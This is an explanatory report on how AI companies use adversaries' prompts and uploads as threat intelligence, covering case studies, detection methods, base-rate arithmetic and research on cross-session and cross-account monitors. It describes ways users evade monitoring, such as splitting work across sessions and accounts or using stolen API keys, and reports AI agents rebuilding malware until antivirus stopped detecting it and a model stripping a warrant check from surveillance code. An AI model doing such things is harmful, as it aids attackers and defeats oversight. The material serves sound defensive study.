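# Adversaries' Prompts and Uploads as Threat Intelligence for AI Companies

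## What AI companies can see of their users

In late 2025 a person with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish secret status reports on covert operations against critics of the Chinese government, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

OpenAI could read those reports because ChatGPT, like Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, runs on servers its maker controls. The company that runs a model this way is its *provider*. An *upload* is anything a user gives the model, whether a typed prompt, pasted text, a file, an image or code, and every upload passes through the provider's servers. Most users have ordinary purposes, but an *adversary* deliberately uses the service to harm others and wants to hide this from the provider. Somebody who asks a careless question about explosives is not an adversary, and neither is a security tester who has told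 the provider about the test.

*Threat intelligence* is checked information about who is attacking whom, how and why, that someone can use to prevent harm. An adversary's upload is only raw material for it. For example, OpenAI banned a group of romance scammers, probably in Cambodia, whose inputs suggested they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, but the company said it could not independently verify the figure.

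### The path of a prompt

Encryption protects a prompt on its way from the user's device, so the owner of a café's wifi cannot read it. That protection ends when the prompt arrives, because commercial models work on readable text and someone has to decrypt the prompt before the model can answer it. OpenAI tells developers that the internet company Cloudflare, a contractor, handles the decryption on some of its regional addresses. By contrast, the company behind an end-to-end encrypted messaging app such as Signal passes along messages it cannot read.

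Automated checks come next. A *classifier* scores a conversation for signs of a given kind of misuse, and some classifiers are fast enough to stop an answer before it reaches the user. Anthropic runs these real-time classifiers even on traffic it has agreed not to store, according to *Covered Models*, a page of rules for its most capable systems. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material as they arrive. The model then answers or refuses.

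After that, the exchange is usually stored, both to give users a history and to let the provider look for abuse. For developers' traffic, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" that can hold the prompts, the responses and the classifiers' verdicts on them. Stored records matter to investigators because a scheme may look harmless in any single exchange. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or about what security tools can detect.

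### What the provider holds

AI companies can see more than a user's conversations. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026, version of 18 May), which covers consumer accounts, lists the user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. It also lists the user's IP address, browser, device identifiers, time zone, times of use, and a rough location inferred from the IP address. If users connect their address book or another online service, OpenAI receives data from those too. The company also receives information from outside security partners, and it reserves the right to monitor any content on its platforms for fraud, illegal activity and misuse.

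Investigators and courts divide such records into two kinds. *Content* is what a user wrote or uploaded and what the model wrote back. *Non-content data* is everything else: account details, payments and connection records. The law treats the two differently when governments request them, and OpenAI's developer documentation makes a similar distinction between "customer content" and "system data". A classifier's verdict is harder to categorize. OpenAI describes it as metadata derived from content, but someone who reads that a conversation scored high for cyberattack planning learns a good deal about what the user wrote.

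Account metadata, such as email addresses and times of activity, can be more useful than prompts for identifying people. In one case from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) banned accounts whose activity overlapped with that of known hacking groups. The email address behind at least one of the accounts had also reportedly sent phishing messages, which connected the account to an attack that other companies had already described. In another case, which OpenAI named "Silver Lining Playbook", the operators' emails purported to come from a Hong Kong consultancy. But the accounts were mostly active during business hours in mainland China, and the prompts were in the simplified characters usual there, so both the timing and the text suggested that the operators were from the mainland.

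Connection data can also mislead. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, so operators there reach them through virtual private networks, which replace a user's internet address with that of a server elsewhere. OpenAI then logs the server's country instead of the user's.

### What the provider does not see

An AI company cannot see what a user does with an answer after copying it out of the chat. OpenAI's investigators found that accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, had generated seven tweets from one prompt. They searched X and found six of the seven, under six different account names. One had more than 150,000 views and another had 57. The investigators could not confirm how the text got from ChatGPT to those accounts, and they could not have learned from the chat records how many people would read it. Companies have to get that kind of information from social networks,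 victims and the open web.

A provider cannot see work that never touches its servers. An *open-weight model* is one whose files anybody can download and run on their own machines, and its developer cannot see how they use it. The Chinese status reports referred to the use of two such models, DeepSeek and Qwen. The same user had earlier asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, and OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help only because the user came back about two weeks later with a progress report to edit.

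A third blind spot is adversaries' use of other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the announcement that accompanied its February report, notes that adversaries may use different models at different points in their work. One provider may therefore see an operation's translations while another sees its code, and neither may recognise the operation from its own share.

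### How the type of account changes the view

AI companies have the fullest records of consumer accounts. OpenAI keeps conversations on ChatGPT's free and individual paid plans until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days unless it has safety or legal reasons to keep them longer. It may also keep material from accounts it has banned. Users therefore cannot reliably hide a chat from an ongoing investigation by deleting it.

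Business customers have a contract instead of the consumer privacy policy, and the contract also lets an employer's administrators access the content of staff accounts. In a notice about the *New York Times*'s demands for user data, OpenAI explained that each member decides whether to keep conversations on its Team plan, while administrators decide for everyone on its Enterprise and Edu plans.

Providers have less direct contact with people who use their models through programming access, usually called an API. The provider's customer is the developer, who writes software that sends prompts to the model automatically, and the provider may not know who uses that software. The Cambodian romance scam operation was itself an API customer. It automated part of its chats with Indonesian men looking for a date, so the victims presumably wrote some of the text that OpenAI received.

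Zero data retention limits what a company can see of its users the most. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that the company will not keep prompts or responses after processing them, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. A company that hasn't kept last week's exchange cannot compare it with today's, which is the difficulty Houze described. Anthropic responded to this difficulty in June 2026 by requiring at least 30 days' storage for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Many customers in regulated industries objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise, in which the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems search them for patterns, and the customer's staff receive the alerts. While Anthropic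 phases this in, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing, gives OpenAI an alert's category and severity but none of the text that triggered it.

These designs may well catch misuse, but they yield much less threat intelligence. A provider that learns only "cyberattack, severe" can close the account, but it cannot identify or warn the target unless the customer chooses to share more. The loss is limited because spies and scammers mostly do not open accounts through banks and hospitals. OpenAI's new system does not extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, as Axios noted, so an adversary who signs up for one still leaves the full record. However, Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen credentials of enterprise customers, and an intruder who uses a bank's login gets the same privacy protections as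 the bank.

### Telephone, email and chatbot

Telephone and email companies have faced similar questions for decades, and their rules are the obvious precedents, but they see different things about their customers than AI companies do. A telephone company mostly sees who called whom, when and for how long, and does not ordinarily record the calls. An email company stores messages, mostly finished ones that somebody decided to send.

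An AI provider sees users' drafts and plans, and the questions they ask when they don't yet know how to do something. It also sees remarks that no one would send to a target. Some workers in the Cambodian scam, for example, gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. Email accounts also contain drafts, and search engines have long collected people's questions, but a chatbot gathers all of this in one place along with the explanation, because users who want useful help have to say what it is for. People asking about a lump, a divorce or a debt have to explain their situations too.

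An AI provider cannot see who, if anyone, receives a message its user drafts. An email company can watch one phishing message go out to four hundred addresses, but an AI provider has only the text. The user may send it to many people, send it to nobody, or use it in a staff training course.

### Public reporting since 2024

Social networks published reports on hostile accounts before AI companies did. In August 2023, for example, Meta attributed a large Chinese network known as Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. AI providers took up the practice in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI published their first reports on state-linked hackers who had used OpenAI's models. Anthropic published its first threat report in March 2025. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025), OpenAI welcomed recent reports from both Anthropic and Google. By October 2025, OpenAI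 had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025).

Reports have appeared regularly since then. Anthropic published again in August and November 2025, and then released a long report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers seven areas of harm, including surveillance, weapons and fraud. OpenAI has moved towards shorter reports on one or two operations each. Many concern *influence operations*, organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August and a report on Russian and Iranian operations in October.

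Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the routine behind such reports. A team detects suspicious activity, investigates it and, where the evidence allows, works out who is responsible, a judgement known as *attribution*. The team then bans the accounts, improves the company's defences and shares what it has learned with governments, other companies or the public.

These publications are the main evidence on the subject, but the companies choose which cases to include. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so they don't show how common misuse is. The companies also have interests of their own. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese campaigns against American data centres and against OpenAI itself, so its evidence, though it may be sound, comes from a party to the dispute.

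### What has to be weighed

When a provider reads adversaries' uploads to prevent harm, the amount of harm at stake varies widely. OpenAI thought the Cambodian romance scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The videos OpenAI traced to the campaign against Takaichi had at most four views each.

Monitoring for adversaries also intrudes on everyone else's privacy. A provider cannot know in advance which accounts are hostile, so its classifiers must score innocent conversations too and will sometimes flag one. Adversaries' files also contain information about bystanders. The scammers' status reports identified each victim and estimated how much more money the gang could extract. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that a Russian operation in Latin America employed local researchers who apparently did not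 know whom they were working for.

It is unclear how long this source will last. A banned adversary learns that somebody was reading, and the others learn it from published reports. They can strip the revealing details from their prompts or move to a tool that no provider watches, a shift known as *displacement*. The Chinese status reports suggest that some of the work already runs on local models. Yet the operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report had also used ChatGPT to edit their work reports, and OpenAI could not say why they had picked an American model over a Chinese one. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* again included passages on internal reporting, for both the Russian and Iranian operations.

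## What adversaries' documents and prompts have revealed

The user who asked ChatGPT to polish secret status reports gave OpenAI a detailed description of how Chinese police harass the government's critics at home and abroad, work the user called "cyber special operations". The inside evidence comes from a single account, as CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out, but the user kept returning with new updates to edit. Lyngaas likened the result to a diary in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*.

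### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician, now prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. According to OpenAI, the plan had six parts. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi, pose as foreign residents of Japan and email politicians to complain about her views on immigration, and accuse her of far-right leanings. They would also stir up discontent over the cost of living, try to turn Japanese anger towards American tariffs and away from China, and post positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

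ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report that followed the plan's structure but left out Inner Mongolia. In it, the user said that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched a set of hashtags, and that social networks had taken down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

It is unclear what the operators used instead of ChatGPT. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reported that they had probably run Chinese models on their own machines. OpenAI's written report supports this only weakly. In one monthly update, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm the claim, which concerns the province's work in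 general, not the Takaichi campaign. Some of the campaign's cartoons were labelled as AI-generated, so the operators probably had an image generator. They may have written the comments by hand.

### Three hundred operators and a hundred tactics

The campaign against Takaichi was a small part of what the user described. One draft report claimed that 300 operators in the user's province worked on influence operations across Chinese and foreign platforms. Other updates mentioned similar teams in other provinces, and OpenAI inferred from these a national staff of at least several hundred. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, told reporters the effort was "industrialized," according to Axios.

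The user mentioned more than 100 tactics at different times. Many were ordinary trolling, such as flooding a critic's posts with irrelevant replies, but others took more thought. Operators reportedly tried to silence a dissident known on X as Hui Bo by posting abusive replies, provoking Hui into arguing back, and then filing thousands of complaints about Hui's answers. They created dozens of lookalike accounts so that people searching for Hui would find the fakes. They also impersonated leading dissidents on Bluesky, a newer social network, before the real ones could open accounts there.

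Some of the work happened offline. In one case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them, and circulated the pictures as if members of the public had made the posters. In another, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in America, that their public statements had broken the law. The user also quoted a security official as saying that operators had forged documents from an American county court to get a social network to remove an account. They had not completed the attempt, but the official thought it showed potential.

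Despite this effort, the online results were mostly poor. In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. These figures come from the operation itself, but an official reporting to superiors has little reason to understate the results.

Shares and comments are a poor measure of harassment, though. One pro-Taiwan account holder reportedly received terrorist images by direct message, and such messages harm the recipient even if no one else sees them. The user claimed some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely, and OpenAI thought such claims "should not be taken lightly", but three of the main targets were still active on X at the end of November 2025.

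### The hashtag, the logo and the obituary

OpenAI's investigators searched the public internet for what the user had described. The most useful clue was a rare Japanese hashtag from the status report, which OpenAI translates as "right-wing symbiont". They found it in a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, starting in late October 2025. The posts carried memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and about American tariffs, both themes from the plan. Many of the accounts were also created in late October. In November, other accounts posted the same memes with a more idiomatic version of the hashtag, and one YouTube channel used both versions for the same video. This suggests that the operators had corrected their Japanese.

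One of the X accounts also linked this campaign to an older one. It posted the hashtag on 19 November after being silent since January, when its only activity was nine replies attacking "Teacher Li", the online name of the dissident Li Ying, and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The ChatGPT user had named both as targets.

The second clue concerned a website that the user claimed the teams had built to publish personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The user described it as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same phrase appears in the logo of Revealscum, a site OpenAI had linked to the Spamouflage network in May 2024.

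The third was a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died. According to the user, operators had made an obituary and gravestone photographs for him and posted them in bulk. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in October 2023 that such material spread that August. OpenAI's investigators also found an X account named "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary on 24 August 2023.

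The hashtag is the strongest of these matches because the user gave ChatGPT the campaign's themes about two weeks before the posts began to appear. The user therefore cannot have read about the campaign online and taken credit for it. The website and the obituary were already public when the user mentioned them, so a well-informed outsider could have described both. They show that the user was writing about real events, but they are weaker evidence of who was responsible. OpenAI accordingly says it cannot attribute the funeral account to any specific operation.

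Smaller matches give the claims some support. X had restricted Hui Bo's account, and five Bluesky accounts impersonating Hui were all created on the same day in December 2024. But OpenAI could not see whether anyone had filed the false complaints, because only X has those records. Nor can an internet search confirm what officers did with posters in a critic's home town.

### Reports and staff reviews

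Other adversaries have uploaded internal paperwork. In June 2025, Nimmo and colleagues described "Sneer Review", a set of accounts, probably Chinese, that wrote social media comments in bulk. Some comments attacked a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. Others made a smear against the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch look popular. The accounts generated 220 comments about Baloch, and the TikTok video carrying the smear showed 199 comments.

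The same users asked ChatGPT to write a performance review of the operation. It contained timelines, the platforms they had targeted and the routine for maintaining accounts, which began with logging in to each one and checking its activity. Investigators saw behaviour on social networks that closely matched this routine. Investigators learn from such a review that scattered comments belong to one managed operation, and how its staff run their accounts. Social networks can then look for the same routine. One user's remark about working for the Chinese Propaganda Department was of little use because OpenAI had no independent evidence for it.

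Staff documents can also show who controls an organisation that looks independent. Anthropic banned a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, Central African Republic, who produced material for a local radio station. The user had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, then scored employees' articles and asked which employees to keep or fire. Listeners could not have learned about the contracts from the broadcasts, which sounded like those of a Central African station.

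### Work for clients

Work reports can show that an operation is a business. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI described a group of accounts it named "Data Center Bandwagon". The users wrote in Chinese but posed online as Americans of various backgrounds, and complained that data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. OpenAI judged that they were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. It did not name the company or the clients.

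These users also had ChatGPT edit reports on their methods. One report, about Facebook, recommended building believable personas from posts about daily life, combining unpaid posts with advertisements, and keeping backup accounts. It also advised separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. Facebook's investigators could learn from such a document what the operators think Facebook looks for.

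Adversaries have also used AI to write sales pitches. A Philippine marketing company, Comm&Sense, used ChatGPT to write a pitch that mentioned five TikTok channels promoting President Marcos, and Nimmo and colleagues found all five. In another case, Chinese users generated marketing material about fake social media campaigns and the recruitment of intelligence sources. The claims in that material were consistent with the group's online activity, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

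But sellers exaggerate. A user connected to the Russian network Rybar drafted proposals for political campaigns in Africa, including one with a yearly budget of up to $600,000, and OpenAI found no matching activity on the ground.

### Source code

Code is often better evidence of what adversaries are building than their sales material, because code has to work. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes users, probably Chinese, who were promoting a tool they called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to their sales material, it collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, looked for calls to demonstrate about human rights in China, and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not verify any of this. But another account in the group asked ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to be for the same tool, and this code mostly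 used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. From this, OpenAI learned that somebody was building the tool and that it ran on a model whose use OpenAI could not monitor, but it could not tell whether anyone had used the tool.

Code changes can reveal decisions that a seller would not advertise. Anthropic found that a consultant, probably in Bamako, had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, covered roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. One component wrote an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer entered. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from that component.

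### Attack tools and target lists

Hackers' uploads are the most immediately useful because they can identify victims. Anthropic uses the label GTG-20006 for a group of Russian-speaking spies. Its attribution agrees with public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The group used Claude at nearly every stage of its work. It built malware for Windows, a kit for attacking phones, a tool for stealing passwords from browsers, and a phishing platform that imitated government organisations. AI agents checked whether security products detected the malware. If any did, the agents modified and rebuilt it until none did.

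Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations from the group's plans, reconnaissance and live attacks. They included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group was especially interested in drones. It stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the design, including parts, suppliers and an unannounced product. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, looking for people connected with Ukraine.

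A provider with such a list can warn the organisations on it, some of them perhaps before an attack succeeds. It can also extract *indicators*, traces such as web domains, file fingerprints or account names that let others recognise the same adversary. A group like this one soon makes its indicators useless, because its agents change the files as soon as a security product detects them. Its targets are harder to change, because they depend on what the group's superiors want to know.

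Indicators have protected people in at least one clear case. In its February 2025 report, OpenAI described potentially North Korean users who were debugging code that contained web addresses for downloading malicious programs. Security companies did not know these addresses. OpenAI removed the users' details and submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security vendors now reliably detect the programs.

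| Material | Example | What an investigator can learn | What usually remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status reports and staff reviews | "Cyber special operations" (OpenAI); "Sneer Review" (Nimmo and colleagues) | Targets, tactics, staffing and daily routine | Whether staff exaggerated for their superiors |
| Work reports and sales pitches | "Data Center Bandwagon" (OpenAI) | Whether a contractor does the work, for what sort of client and by what methods | The client's identity, and whether the seller can deliver |
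| Source code | "Peer Review" (OpenAI); Lakana 360 (Anthropic) | What a tool can do, which models it uses and which legal controls its makers removed | Whether anyone uses the tool, and against whom |
| Attack tools and target lists | GTG-20006 (Anthropic) | Whom to warn, and which indicators to share | Which planned attacks took place, and what the attackers did elsewhere |

### A count of 832 hackers' accounts

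*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looks more broadly than the case studies, analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic wrote a summary of what each user had done, and the researchers matched the actions in these summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. They identified 13,873 actions and 482 techniques.

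The researchers chose the 832 accounts from the hackers' accounts that Anthropic banned that year, picking ones with enough detail to map, so the sample is not random. It would probably include somebody who worked with Claude for weeks, but not somebody whom a classifier caught after one request for ransomware.

Within this group, 560 users, or 67.3%, had Claude help them develop malware. Almost as many wanted help disguising files or code. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for "lateral movement", which means going from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. These requests complement what defenders see, because a company that suffers a break-in can study the malware on its machines but did not see the attacker write it. However, the percentages only cover work that hackers brought to Claude.

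The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, how much Claude contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. A conventional risk formula multiplies its factors, so an account with no known victim would score zero. With addition, a user who has built working malware but not yet used it still gets a substantial score. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

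Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. It presents this as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous. The techniques changed in the same direction. Between the two halves, the use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing, a common way of getting in, fell by 8.6%.

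The rise may have other causes. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic's investigators got better at finding or documenting serious hackers, the share would have gone up even if hackers had not changed. The score also includes Claude's own contribution, so a more capable Claude could raise it even if users asked for the same things as before. The researchers also write that the number of hackers using AI is growing, which may well be true, but a percentage within a selected group cannot show it.

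A count of techniques can understate the risk an account poses. The group behind a largely automated espionage campaign, which Anthropic disrupted in late 2025, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk users. But its risk score was 100, because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. No single technique reveals this, so an investigator has to look at how the group's requests fit together.

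### Why adversaries upload such things

All these people had reasons for secrecy, yet they gave their work to an American company. Several explanations are plausible, but some have much better evidence than others.

Translation is the best-documented use, because users ask for it outright and have to submit the messages they want translated. The Cambodian romance scammers had ChatGPT translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, according to OpenAI. Anthropic banned a Chinese-speaking user who knew no Arabic and was trying to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters. Claude wrote the user's messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived.

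The status reports and performance reviews are direct evidence that adversaries also use chatbots for paperwork. The habit is not limited to China, and *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reported that Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to update their bosses. Staff at spy agencies and police bureaus have reports due, and they probably dislike writing them as much as other office workers do, but that is a guess.

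There is some evidence that adversaries reveal their activities to AI models for convenience. Nimmo and colleagues thought that a group of fraudulent job applicants, whose behaviour resembled North Korean schemes, had probably built AI into every step to save effort, and had thereby exposed every step. Users also get better help if they give the model more information. Anthropic describes weapons engineers in northern Yemen who test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned within hours to ask Claude why it had failed. They could hardly have asked without revealing the test. It is clear from the prompts that they saved time, but not whether they weighed this against the risk.

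Adversaries may believe that nobody reads their prompts, but this is an inference, and the evidence is mixed. The Takaichi planner's behaviour fits it, since the user brought proof of the campaign to the service that had refused to help. But a Chinese official may not have cared who read the prompts, since an American company could do little more than close the account.

Other users clearly expected monitoring. The engineers in Yemen hid what their software was for and divided the work among many sessions so that no single one would reveal it. Three groups of Iranian propagandists used virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers to get around Anthropic's block on Iran. But in conversation they repeatedly named their institutions and roles, and some of their documents had official branding in the footer. Their behavior suggests that they worried about the automated checks that could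 keep them out and much less about a human reader.

Investigators also mainly see the adversaries who carelessly revealed something. Someone who removed names from the text, translated it with another tool and asked only harmless-looking questions would be hard to notice. Adversaries as a whole may therefore be more careful than those in the published cases.

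## Finding hostile accounts among ordinary users

Investigators cannot read an adversary's status reports until something leads them to the account. Anthropic gets its leads from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. A lead can be as slight as some AI-generated social media posts, which is where OpenAI began the investigation it published in August 2026. Many of the posts promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community and gave an address in Israel. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The posts were part of a much larger influence operation, run at least partly from Russia, which had used ChatGPT for little more than promotion.

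### Where leads come from

Classifiers can check every conversation, including those of people nobody suspects yet. They work best when the purpose is clear from the request and few innocent people would ask for the same thing. For example, Anthropic credits its internal detections with finding a user who was building software to run about a thousand fake X accounts and target Malaysian voters constituency by constituency.

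Classifiers do worse when the text is ordinary. A user in Kenya had Claude write tweets in batches of 50, many praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and used the same routine to advertise retail brands. A classifier strict enough to flag the political tweets would probably also flag a lot of normal marketing. Anthropic found this user after OpenAI shared a tip about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform.

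Grouping similar conversations can reveal repetition that no single conversation shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies wanted to train their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst, as many honest customers do. It became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic also has a privacy-protecting tool, Clio, that groups conversations by topic. But grouping is of little use for finding a user who resembles nobody else on the service, as may be the case with a lone consultant building a surveillance platform.

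Providers can also look for accounts that share something with one they have already banned. In the distillation case, Anthropic found accounts with the same payment methods and synchronised activity, and traced some of them to individual researchers at DeepSeek. Such links help identify accounts even when the prompts are unremarkable, which matters because banned users come back. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and Nimmo and colleagues described how a probably Russian influence operation returned, this time seeking prompts for video generators.

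Links don't help investigators find a newcomer, though, and can lead them to the wrong person. A French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that developers' software uses to reach a model. According to Anthropic, the hacker's requests blended in with those of the keys' real owners. An investigator who relied only on account details would have identified one of those owners instead of the hacker.

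Partners supply context that the provider lacks. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, gave Anthropic a tip that led it to a user who was managing a radio station's staff in Bangui. The project had already reported that Wagner created and funded the station, a connection that a request for a job description would not have revealed. However, a provider that relies only on tips will miss accounts that nobody else has noticed.

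The last source is the open internet, where security companies publish the email addresses that hackers use for phishing. A provider can compare these with its own registrations. Criminals also advertise online, and OpenAI (2025) linked accounts that were developing malware to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in the groups' Telegram channel. Publication times can also reveal coordination. In September 2025, a set of supposedly independent news websites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, and Anthropic traced about 70 such sites to one Claude user. Public traces tend to come late, because the articles have to be online before anyone can compare them, and spies who never publish anything may leave none.

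Investigations usually combine several of these sources. Anthropic used both automated safeguards and its investigators to find the 832 hackers' accounts in its study of attack techniques.

### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to adversaries. Its classifier flags 90% of the hostile accounts and 0.1% of the innocent ones. A *false positive* is an innocent account or conversation that a detection system flags.

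The classifier flags 900 adversaries. But 0.1% of the other 99,999,000 accounts is about 100,000, so the share of flags that are right is

900 ÷ (900 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%.

Even if the classifier caught every adversary, false flags would still outnumber true ones by 100 to one. The provider has to reduce the false flags, usually by adding a second, slower check that looks only at the flagged accounts. If this check keeps 90% of the true flags and 0.5% of the false ones, it leaves 810 adversaries and about 500 innocent users.

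| | Classifier alone | With a second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile accounts flagged | 900 | 810 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | about 100,000 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 62% |
| Reviewers' time, at 15 minutes an account | about 25,000 hours | about 330 hours |
| Innocent conversations people read, at ten an account | about 1 million | about 5,000 |

The 15 minutes and the ten conversations are assumptions, and a complicated espionage case would take far longer. On these figures, a provider with only the classifier would need about 14 people working full time for a year, and they would spend most of that time reading the chats of people who had done nothing wrong. Adding the second stage would cut the work to about eight weeks for one person.

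The second stage misses another 90 adversaries, bringing the total missed to 190. It also moves most of the reading from people to software. If the software checks ten conversations per account, it reads about a million innocent conversations so that people need to read only 5,000. Users may reasonably mind software reading their chats much less than people doing so, but it is still a search of their chats.

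The example is also optimistic in some ways. The second stage can clear so many innocent users only if it has evidence that the classifier lacked. If the classifier flagged a crime novelist for vocabulary, a second check of the same vocabulary will flag the novelist again. Payment records or the rest of the novel would show that the novelist is innocent.

A provider also does not know how many adversaries it has, because it cannot count the ones it misses. If there were 100 instead of 1,000, the same two stages would flag 81 adversaries and 500 innocent users, so only 14% of the flags would be correct.

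The effect of an error rate also depends on whether it applies to accounts or to conversations. Somebody who has 500 conversations in a year, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, has a 39% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. A false flag does little harm if a second check clears it, but it can do great harm if it leads to a mistaken report to the police.

### Joining one user's conversations

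Adversaries can also weaken the first stage by splitting a harmful project across many conversations, as the weapons engineers in Yemen did. A check that examines each conversation separately may then miss the project.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much a detector gains by considering all of a user's sessions together. They tested three detectors on a balanced set of 336 scenarios drawn from real ChatGPT conversations and simulated attacks. One detector judged each session separately. 96% of its flags were correct, but it found only 45% of the attacks. Another chose the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history, judged them together, and found 72% of the attacks.

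Their own detector, Magnet, uses checklists, written by experts, of the components each attack requires. The list for phishing might include a page that collects passwords, a deceptive email and instructions for putting the page online. After each session, a language model reads the AI's answers and marks the components the user has obtained. Marks are never removed, and Magnet flags the user when enough of any one list is complete. It found 75% of the attacks, and its other scores imply that about 95% of its flags were right.

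Isak and Dressman track what users have obtained because users can easily lie about why they want it. This can make honest users look suspicious, since a web developer may collect several items on the phishing list in a normal month. A checklist also covers only attacks that experts have thought of, and the researchers tried just two, phishing and a simple incendiary device.

The precision would also not stay this high in a real population. The single-session detector's 96% precision on a balanced set of 336 scenarios means that it wrongly flagged about three of the 168 innocent ones, or 1.8%. Three errors are too few to estimate the rate well, but if it were 1.8%, the provider in the example above would flag 1.8 million innocent accounts.

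### Stateful monitoring across accounts

Magnet follows a single user ID, so if an adversary uses several accounts, it ends up with several incomplete checklists. *Stateful monitoring* keeps evidence across conversations and accounts instead of judging each conversation alone. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks spread over many accounts and found that an ordinary monitor caught these only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. They then built a stateful monitor that works while users are waiting for their answers.

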